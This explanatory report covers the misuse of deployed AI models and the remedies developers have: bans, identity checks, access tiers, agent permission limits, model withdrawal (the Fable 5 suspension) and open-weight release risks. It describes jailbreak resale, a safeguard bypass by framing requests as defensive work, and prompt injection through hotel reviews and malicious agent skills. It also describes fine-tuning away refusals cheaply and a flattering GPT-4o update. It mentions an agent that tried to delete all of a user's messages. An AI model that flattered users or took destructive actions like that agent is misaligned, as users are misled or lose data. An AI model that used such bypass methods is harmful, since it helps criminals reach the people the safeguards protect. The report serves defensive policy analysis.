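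Per-account usage caps do almost nothing when an abuser spreads requests across many accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests a day per account, and no customer would accept a limit low enough to stop it.

### Checking who is asking

An identity check makes opening a new account harder than it is with only an email address, and can stop a banned person from returning under the same name. Willing (2026), in *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, described a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic has since described checking identity selectively. When its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to prove who they are, and it bans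 accounts that fail.

Selective identity checks spare most customers from handing over a passport, but an attacker who looks ordinary may never be checked. Others use someone else's account. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, had stolen an API key, a code that lets software use a model on a customer's account. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The real customer could have passed any identity check, so to detect the attackers, the developer would have had to notice a change in how the account was used.

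### Resale and the single paying customer

One account can also serve many people. Kriminal is a chatbot sold to criminals as an uncensored model built from scratch. The security company ThreatDown examined the website's code and reports in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* that Kriminal has no model of its own. It forwards customers' messages to commercial models, mainly Grok, adding the same jailbreak each time.

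Subscriptions start at $12.99 a month for about 200 messages, or 6.5 cents each. A reseller has to pay for a jailbreak only once and can spread the cost over all its customers, who don't need any skill themselves. FAR.AI's average cost for a Grok 4.5 jailbreak was $58, and Kriminal claims more than 2,300 customers. Raising the price of a jailbreak is therefore a weaker defence than it looks, unless the developer also finds the resellers.

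Closing Kriminal's account with Grok would cut off all those customers from its main model at once. SiliconANGLE reported that Grok's terms prohibit jailbreaks and resale, but that no one had said publicly whether the accounts involved had been closed. Kriminal could switch suppliers, since it already sends some work to other companies' models. ThreatDown points out that each supplier sees only its own part of the business. For example, the payment company sees a payment but not what the customer bought.

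Resale also makes it harder to judge an account by its behaviour. Anthropic found that an account which had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, though it had at first appeared to belong to one user. One of the customers was drafting a grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A developer that bans a relay may cut off a dangerous customer and several harmless ones without learning who any of them were.

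Companies can see more of an operation if they share what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom stick to one platform and sometimes use several AI models for different parts of an operation. Anthropic found the same when it investigated a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, at least 25,000 people chatted with personas run by Claude on apps that the studio presented as fully human. Other companies' models produced the pictures and suggested replies for hired staff. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and passed the details to those companies, which had no other obvious way to know what their models were being used for.

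### When one success is enough

Limits on volume work best when harm grows with the number of outputs, as with spam or fake nudes, and work badly when a single answer does most of the damage. Suppose 1,000 people each want the same dangerous instructions, and the safeguards fail on 1% of attempts. If the developer bans each person after 20 attempts, about 18% will still succeed at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). If each returns with four more accounts, about 63% will succeed, and any one of them can then send the instructions to everyone else.

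O'Brien and colleagues say that if a user has already circulated a design for a pathogen, the developer has failed to contain that incident, though it may still prevent others by restricting access. For harms like this, most of the protection has to come from preventing the first successful misuse.

Hacking falls in between, because a ban can protect the next victim even if it comes too late for the current one. The time to act can be very short. In one attack that Anthropic investigated, the intruders went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so a team that reviews alerts every morning would have missed it.

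### Keeping conversations for investigation

A developer needs records of past use to find abusers, because one request may look harmless even when a week of requests from the same account clearly doesn't. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it therefore required all prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days. Businesses could no longer choose zero data retention, under which the provider stores none of their conversations. Anthropic said the records would help it study and stop jailbreaks, and admitted that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers".

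CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company reversed the policy less than three months later, after business customers objected. The month before the reversal, OpenAI had announced a rival system, Private Safety Processing, which is supposed to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and answers. O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that cautious companies could lose customers to less cautious ones, and that pressure seems to have led to Anthropic's reversal.

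Under Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, businesses that want zero retention keep the records themselves, on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. This would protect an honest bank's secrets from Anthropic, but it would also leave a dishonest customer holding the evidence of its own misuse. Anthropic lists abuse of zero retention among the ways that researchers linked to hostile states have evaded its controls. The scheme's safety will depend heavily on how carefully the company vets customers before letting them use it.

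The privacy objection is still serious. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and Rescorla notes that a provider could misuse those records or lose them in a data breach. A court can also demand them, as when OpenAI had to hand over more than 20 million chat logs in its litigation with the New York Times. Deleting records after 30 days reduces these risks, but Anthropic's original policy let the company keep them longer for a safety investigation or if the law required it. Keeping records only for models with dangerous capabilities, as that policy did, seems a reasonable compromise. Keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely in case some prove useful would be much harder to justify.

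### Different access for different people

A developer can also vary its safeguards depending on who is using the model. Mythos 5, for example, is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only approved partners can use it. Anthropic applies its rules for these models wherever it offers them, so a customer can't avoid the rules by buying access through another company's cloud platform.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. When GPT-5.5-Cyber launched, the technology news site The Decoder described two levels of access above the public model. One loosened the filters for people doing defensive work. The other, GPT-5.5-Cyber itself, refused the fewest requests and was meant for authorised attempts to break into systems. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers, while requests that could enable real harm remain restricted.

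Even with vetting, attackers can break into an approved account. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping its model available to approved customers during an attack but decides that their accounts aren't secure enough. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI requires individuals using its most permissive models to turn on extra account security, while organisations can instead confirm that their staff log in by a method that resists phishing. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may also limit access to these models where it can't see how they are being used, as under zero data retention.

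Tiers are useful mainly because they let a developer help defenders without giving the same help to everyone. From its experience with biology, Anthropic now believes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. In one case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. The same work could have produced paralysing agents, and a classifier can't distinguish between these aims from the request alone.

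But the researcher in that case was using Claude from a region that Anthropic doesn't serve, and the company banned the account in May 2026 for evading the restriction. The case was concerning, partly because a state-supported programme was involved. Yet when Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. If that month was typical, most of the research a strict regional ban would stop is harmless. A trusted-user programme won't help those scientists if their country makes them ineligible.

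Tiers can also disadvantage people in countries that the company does serve. At launch, GPT-5.5-Cyber was available only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. In June 2026, the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return, first for a set of American organisations. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the same help as a large bank but has no security department to vouch for them. OpenAI reduces this unfairness by letting individuals verify their identity and apply. Developers could reduce it further by publishing their criteria, answering applications quickly and letting people appeal.

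### Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach

Banning the victim of a prompt injection doesn't stop the attacker, so it is better to limit what an AI agent can do. Rescorla recommends assuming that the model inside the agent is malicious. The possible damage then depends mainly on the powers people have given the agent.

This approach works because a model can't send an email or spend money by itself. It writes a formatted request, and ordinary software around the model, called the agent wrapper, carries it out. The wrapper can apply fixed rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. If the wrapper has no function for deleting email, a hidden instruction can't make the agent delete any, unless the agent also has a broader ability, such as running any command on the computer.

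Suppose 100,000 customers each use a travel agency's booking assistant, and an attacker hides instructions in a hotel review that every assistant reads. If the attack works 1% of the time, within the range Dziemian and colleagues found, the attacker controls 1,000 assistants. If each can charge $5,000 to a customer's card, the possible loss is $5 million. If the software around the model requires the customer's approval once an assistant has spent $100, the possible loss falls to $100,000, although the model is just as easy to hijack.

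An agent that can read someone's inbox and write to strangers might leak all of it in a single message, and a spending cap wouldn't prevent that. The deployer could remove one of those powers, or make the user approve any message to a new address. Each restriction makes the agent less useful, and users who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve. It makes sense to ask for approval only when an action could cause serious harm or would be hard to undo.

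The same limits help when there is no attacker. Rescorla mentions a Meta employee whose agent tried to delete all her messages. O'Brien and colleagues included limits on autonomy and on the use of other software in their 2023 list, before most people had used an agent.

Add-ons can undo this work. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes malicious packages disguised as "skills" for OpenClaw, an agent with extensive access to its user's computer. The packages contained hidden routines that could run unauthorised code. OpenClaw now has every skill in its public marketplace scanned, and it blocks the dangerous ones or warns users about them. Scanners miss some malicious code, so a new skill should start with access only to the files and accounts it needs.

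## Withdrawing a model from use

Withdrawal ends everyone's access to a feature or the whole model, temporarily or permanently, whereas bans, caps and access tiers leave the model available to some users. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it quickly because it only has to stop answering requests. It is harder to decide whether the harm prevented would justify the disruption to legitimate users.

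### Pausing, restoring, suspending and retiring

The narrowest kind of withdrawal is to switch off one feature. If attackers are hijacking an agent through web pages, the developer can turn off browsing and leave the rest of the agent working. This is the obvious choice when the dangerous feature is separate from the others, but in a language model it often isn't. For example, attackers looking for bugs in somebody else's program rely on the same ability that customers use to find bugs in their own.

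A developer can also go back to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter users and agree with their bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began restoring the old version three days later, without interrupting the service. The problem came from a fault in training rather than misuse, but the same remedy would work for an update that weakened a safeguard, provided the developer had kept the old version ready to run.

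If there is no safe version to go back to, the developer can suspend the model. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. Tay was an experiment that no business depended on, so the decision was easy. Suspending a model that thousands of companies have built into their products would be much harder.

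Retirement is permanent and usually planned. Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date. Anthropic emails affected customers before that date, and requests to the model fail after it.

An emergency suspension causes the same failures, but without advance warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that a company may be using a model without realising it, because a sales platform or coding tool calls it automatically or always adopts the newest version. Switching models can also require fresh checks, for example if the company has promised its own customers to handle their data in a certain way. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers arrange fallback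 options with customers in advance and write the right to restrict access into their contracts.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to the Miami Herald, the company had earlier warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on Fable 5's safeguards to keep those abilities from the public.

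Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials about the release several times in advance and that they hadn't objected. The Miami Herald's source said that the government had tested and approved Fable 5.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about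 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The directive, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It didn't explicitly order a shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everybody. Lutnick apparently intended this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant that the model couldn't be out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

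Technical staff from both sides met in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost 19 days after it went down, with the classifier Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, described a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

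Some customers complained within days of Fable 5's return that it was blocking basic biology questions and restricting coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Was the bypass serious?

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side on X the day after the directive. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said a trusted partner had got past the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, although it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He said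 the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic patched the flaw.

Anthropic accepted that it had left the model running. It defended this by saying that the bypass was narrow and that other models would give the same help. On the day of the directive, it said it had confirmed this for other public models, including GPT-5.5. In later tests, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic said that every model it tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5.

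Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for handling software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used some open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and some new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They gave the same requests to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Fable 5 refused their first request but agreed when they asked for ordinary defensive work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing a repair. Moussouris didn't consider this a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help every day.

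Moussouris told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that Anthropic wasn't paying for this opinion. CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter against the suspension. But according to Moussouris, the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how harmless the technique was.

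Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere, but not what a skilled attacker could have got by using the same technique on a harder target. Mowshowitz, who thought the directive was foolish, compares this to a bear that escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, where the important thing is still that it escaped. He suggests settling the question with a test on real, unrepaired software that has a weakness Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Some people would attack it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and others using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, without knowing in advance where the weakness was. If the people using Fable 5 did no better, the bypass would give attackers nothing new. Neither side had evidence like this when Anthropic had to decide.

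Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The words are Anthropic's summary, and strong safeguards can still have holes. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's own documentation in reporting that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak can still be true, but it makes the model sound harder to break than it was.

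Sacks's complaint that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw seems weaker than the complaint that it refused to withdraw the model. Anthropic had less than a day between Amazon's call to officials and the directive, very little time to train and test a classifier. It could have suspended Fable 5 in that time but chose not to.

Moussouris had argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. The repair worked, by Anthropic's account, but it brought more false alarms, and after the model's return Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could produce the same results, so the repair probably did little to reduce any harm from this technique, though it was enough to end the suspension.

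Some people suspected that the real reason was political. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the directive. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this when the two discussed the bypass.

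### When withdrawal is worth its cost

Whether to withdraw a model should depend on how severe the flaw is, how long a repair will take, whether attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and how badly withdrawal would hurt the people who rely on the model. CNAS proposes judging severity by criteria much like those in Anthropic's draft scale, plus whether the jailbreak works in long agent tasks as well as in single answers. The response should match the severity, ranging from patching the flaw, to wider repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access.

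An invented example shows how these considerations fit together. A coding model has a million users, who would each lose an average of $1 worth of work a day without it. Someone publishes a jailbreak, and criminals use it to commit 400 frauds a day, each costing the victim $5,000. A proper fix will take five days.

If the developer leaves the model running, victims lose $10 million over five days (400 frauds a day × $5,000 × 5 days). If it suspends the model, users lose $5 million, so suspension is better. But if 80% of the criminals could use another model, suspension would prevent only 80 frauds a day. It would save victims $2 million over the five days and still cost users $5 million.

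The developer might also have an emergency filter that it can install at once. Suppose the filter stops 90% of the frauds but also blocks 5% of harmless work, and that blocked work costs users $250,000 over the five days. The table shows the losses under each option, excluding frauds that criminals would have committed with another model.

| Response during the five-day repair | No other model gives the same help | 80% of criminals can use another model |
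|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | $10 million | $2 million |
| Suspend it | $5 million | $5 million |
| Run it with an emergency filter | $1.25 million | $450,000 |

The filter is by far the best option in both columns, so a developer should usually look for one before it suspends anything. But if the filter stopped only 30% of the frauds, the total in the first column would be $7.25 million, and suspension would be the better option.

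Suspension costs users $1 million a day here, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than 200 frauds a day. If the number of frauds per day is constant, the length of the repair doesn't affect whether suspension is worthwhile, because both losses grow in proportion to it. The length does matter when the method is spreading. If there are 50 frauds on the first day and the number doubles daily, it reaches 200 on the third day and 800 on the fifth. A developer that can finish the repair in two days could reasonably keep the model running, while one that needs five should suspend it by the fourth day.

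These totals also give equal weight to a dollar lost by a user and a dollar lost by a victim, which is too generous to the developer. The victims never agreed to take part, and losing $5,000 can ruin somebody in a way that losing $1 a day can't. A developer should therefore suspend the model somewhat before the break-even point. It will be tempted to suspend later, because suspension costs it revenue and the frauds cost it nothing unless a court makes it pay. The calculation is also little use for a danger such as help with a pathogen, where one success could be a catastrophe. In that case a credible report might justify a suspension while the developer investigates.

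By this test, the bypass that Amazon found didn't justify a long suspension of Fable 5. The help Fable 5 gave was routine, and weaker models gave it too. A short pause is easier to defend, because officials had an alarming report and would have had time to check Anthropic's statement that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Opus 4.8 was still available, so few customers could have come to depend on the new model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards, partly to set a precedent for when the government has a better reason.

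The suspension of Mythos 5 was harder to justify from the start. The report was about getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5's users already had permission to work without many of them. They were using it to find security flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The directive also shut out UK AISI, one of the bodies best placed to judge whether the safeguards worked. According to reports Mowshowitz collected, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies, and the US government refused.

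### Withdrawing alone

If only one company withdraws its model, it may lose customers, as O'Brien and colleagues warned, and may prevent little harm. Suppose four companies sell models with the same weakness, and criminals use each of them for 100 frauds a day. One company suspends its model, and 90% of the criminals who used it switch to the other three. The total falls from 400 frauds a day to 390. Many of the company's honest customers also switch, and some don't return.

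Something similar happened with customers in June. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States and installing open-weight models, because they now had to plan for political risk. Moussouris thought that cutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had inconvenienced Chinese developers, who learn from American models, but hadn't slowed them down.

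The trouble with this argument is that all four companies can make it. Each can truthfully say that suspending its own model would prevent only ten frauds a day, but suspending all four together could prevent nearly 400, assuming fraudsters could not use an open-weight model instead. Companies could solve much of this problem by quickly sharing the details of a flaw, so that competitors can repair it or suspend their own models at the same time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the industry agree on such an approach before an emergency.

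A company also needs evidence that attackers can switch to other models. Anthropic had a good case because it ran the same tests on other models. Without such tests, the claim is a convenient guess, and it is least likely to be true of the most capable model on the market. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they weren't as capable as Mythos. Even in the invented example, the company that acts alone saves ten people a day from losing $5,000. That may not justify the disruption to its million users, but the company shouldn't claim that withdrawal has no benefit.

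Customers have less reason to leave if the developer can offer them another model while one is withdrawn. Anthropic still sold Opus 4.8, which was good enough for a lot of ordinary programming.

### Older models left on sale

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could produce the same demonstration. If so, the company was already selling models that could do what had alarmed the government. The directive didn't cover these older models, although Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model".

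Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Anthropic now lists it as a legacy model and says it won't retire the model before 5 February 2027. Dubach (2026) confirmed in November that it was still on sale, even though Anthropic was recommending Opus 5.5 for most work and Fable 5.1 for the hardest tasks. A customer or an attacker who finds the newer safeguards too strict can choose an older model from the price list.

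Developers have decent reasons to keep old models available. A business may have spent months testing its software with one version, and a new version can behave differently. Some people are also fond of a particular model. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available partly because many users and researchers valued it (Anthropic, 2026). The company would like to keep every model available indefinitely but says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

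How much an old model's weaker safeguards matter depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended network will want the most capable model available, so that model should have the best safeguards. But a scammer writing fake letters from a bank doesn't need the newest model. For harms like this, a company's products are as easy to misuse as the least protected model it sells, so launching a new model with stricter safeguards does little good while the old one is still on sale.

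Developers could make older models harder to exploit without retiring them early. Classifiers run outside the model, so a developer can add its current ones to an older model without changing the model's weights. These would block some harmless requests, which customers who kept the old version to avoid surprises might resent. A developer could let those customers choose between the newer classifiers and a narrower service, and require identity checks for anyone who needs access without either restriction. At the least, a developer that learns of a serious jailbreak should test every model it still sells, not only the latest.

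### Who can order a withdrawal

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technology. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, called a deemed export. An export law could therefore close a service to Americans at home. Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

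The order received very little review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed it and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported. In a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress called the order a significant new application of export controls. The order may also have exceeded the department's powers. Mowshowitz argues that the rule Lutnick relied on covers exports intended for a short list of countries, not the whole world, and that sending a foreign customer an answer from an American server may not count as exporting the model. Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order, so no court decided either point.

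Officials can also get a company to hold back a model without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. One person familiar with the Fable 5 dispute told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask the provider to comply with its other duties, or to take measures to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the Union. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the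 provider offers there legally binding.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not yet use them during the Fable 5 dispute.

Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Article 93 comes closer to this than a licence requirement issued on a Friday evening, but an evaluation and a dialogue could take too long when attackers are already using a flaw. CNAS suggests preparing for such cases by setting up a permanent team from CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies'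 models and judge how severe it is. With such a team, officials could have tested Amazon's technique on other models themselves before deciding whether Fable 5 had to be withdrawn.

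## When the model's weights are public

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled the service. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model, and it permanently loses most of the milder remedies too, so nearly everything it can do about misuse has to happen before the release.

### What a developer can no longer do

Suppose the image-editing company in the earlier example had published its model instead of running a website. Someone who wants to make fake nude images of strangers downloads the weights and runs them on a rented computer. The company's filter was a separate program on its own servers, so this user doesn't have to get past it. The company could have published the filter along with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone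 with the model can trivially disable such tools.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download. But the user can fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples until it stops refusing. According to Casper and colleagues, whose survey mostly describes the field as of 2025, outside testers had undone even the most resistant safeguards of this kind within several hundred training steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and several hundred take very little time.

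The user can then share the altered model with people who lack the skill to alter it themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

The company has no requests to inspect, so it can't see this abuse and will probably hear about it from victims or journalists. It also has no accounts to limit or ban. It can delete the file from its own page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o within days, but it couldn't have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

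In the invented example of the coding model, criminals committed 400 frauds a day and the repair took five days, so leaving the model running allowed 2,000 frauds. With an open-weight model, the repair would never reach the criminals' copies. At the same rate, they would commit 146,000 frauds in a year, unless they moved to something better or banks learned to stop them. The model's useful work would also continue, so the continuing fraud isn't a reason never to publish weights. But the developer has to weigh the harm and benefit over the model's whole life before publishing, because it can't correct a mistake afterward.

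### Testing what other people could make of it

Before an open release, a developer has to test both the model and the versions other people could make from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system.

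OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could raise the model to the level of danger that the company's safety framework calls High, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI went ahead with the release after finding that the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High, and that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

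The comparison with other open models is the weaker of these two tests. If every developer publishes any model that is only slightly better than the last open one, open models can become very dangerous in small steps, none of which looks significant.

The other test goes out of date, because OpenAI's staff used the best training methods they had in 2025 and attackers can use newer ones. *CyberFactory* (2026) describes researchers who trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on material about real software flaws. Its score on a hacking test rose by 28.5 percentage points to 58.1%, higher than Kimi K2.7's score under the same conditions. Judging Qwen 3.5 by its original score of about 30% would have meant badly underestimating it. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin between what its own testers achieve and what it would consider too dangerous to publish.

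Few developers seem to run even the basic test. When Casper and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to leave the dangerous ability out. While Moonshot was training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this skill to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. For the open release in October 2026, Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

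Moonshot compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, all measured by Moonshot:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
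| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 points higher than its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The extra failures might frustrate an attacker who has to break into one particular system, but they will hardly hinder one who can choose among many systems.

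Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, quotes Moonshot as saying that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more limited goal than making the model harmless. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison is too generous, because the makers of closed models can block requests and ban accounts. A comparison with other open models is fairer, and the cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking ability kept it from outscoring DeepSeek's model. So the cuts may have barely stopped Moonshot from giving attackers a better hacking tool than they could already download.

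The scores are poor evidence about leaving material out from the start of training. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts probably left much of what K3 had already learned. Rathi and Radford (2026) say in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. FAR.AI's test of K3.1 Pro showed that the model's refusals don't prevent misuse of the remaining skill very well either.

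Moonshot still deserves some credit for publishing both scores. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison. If a company publishes only the final score, outsiders can't tell whether its precautions had any effect.

### Can people restore what a developer removed?

The best-known evidence for removing dangerous material before training is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They filtered out text related to dangerous biology, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. When they attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after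 training.

But 10,000 steps don't cost much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable text who knew how to train a model could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for under $100. The paper also tests filtering on models that work with proteins instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave and barely affected their other predictions. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model took at most $79 of rented computing.

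Money is therefore not much of an obstacle, at least for models of this size. An attacker still needs the right data and some skill, which rules out most people who would otherwise ask a chatbot. But only one capable person has to do the work, because people can share the restored model like any other file.

Filtering is especially weak when the dangerous skill overlaps with useful ones. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models without teaching them how to answer a check. The models picked up much of the skill from the rest of the game. Once the researchers added the missing training data, the best-trained models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5% if some preparatory training is counted. A made-up rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much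 data as the real one, so the models weren't simply fast learners. The more a model had improved at chess in general, the less data it needed. Hacking overlaps with programming in much the same way, so a company that wants to remove one and keep the other faces a similar problem.

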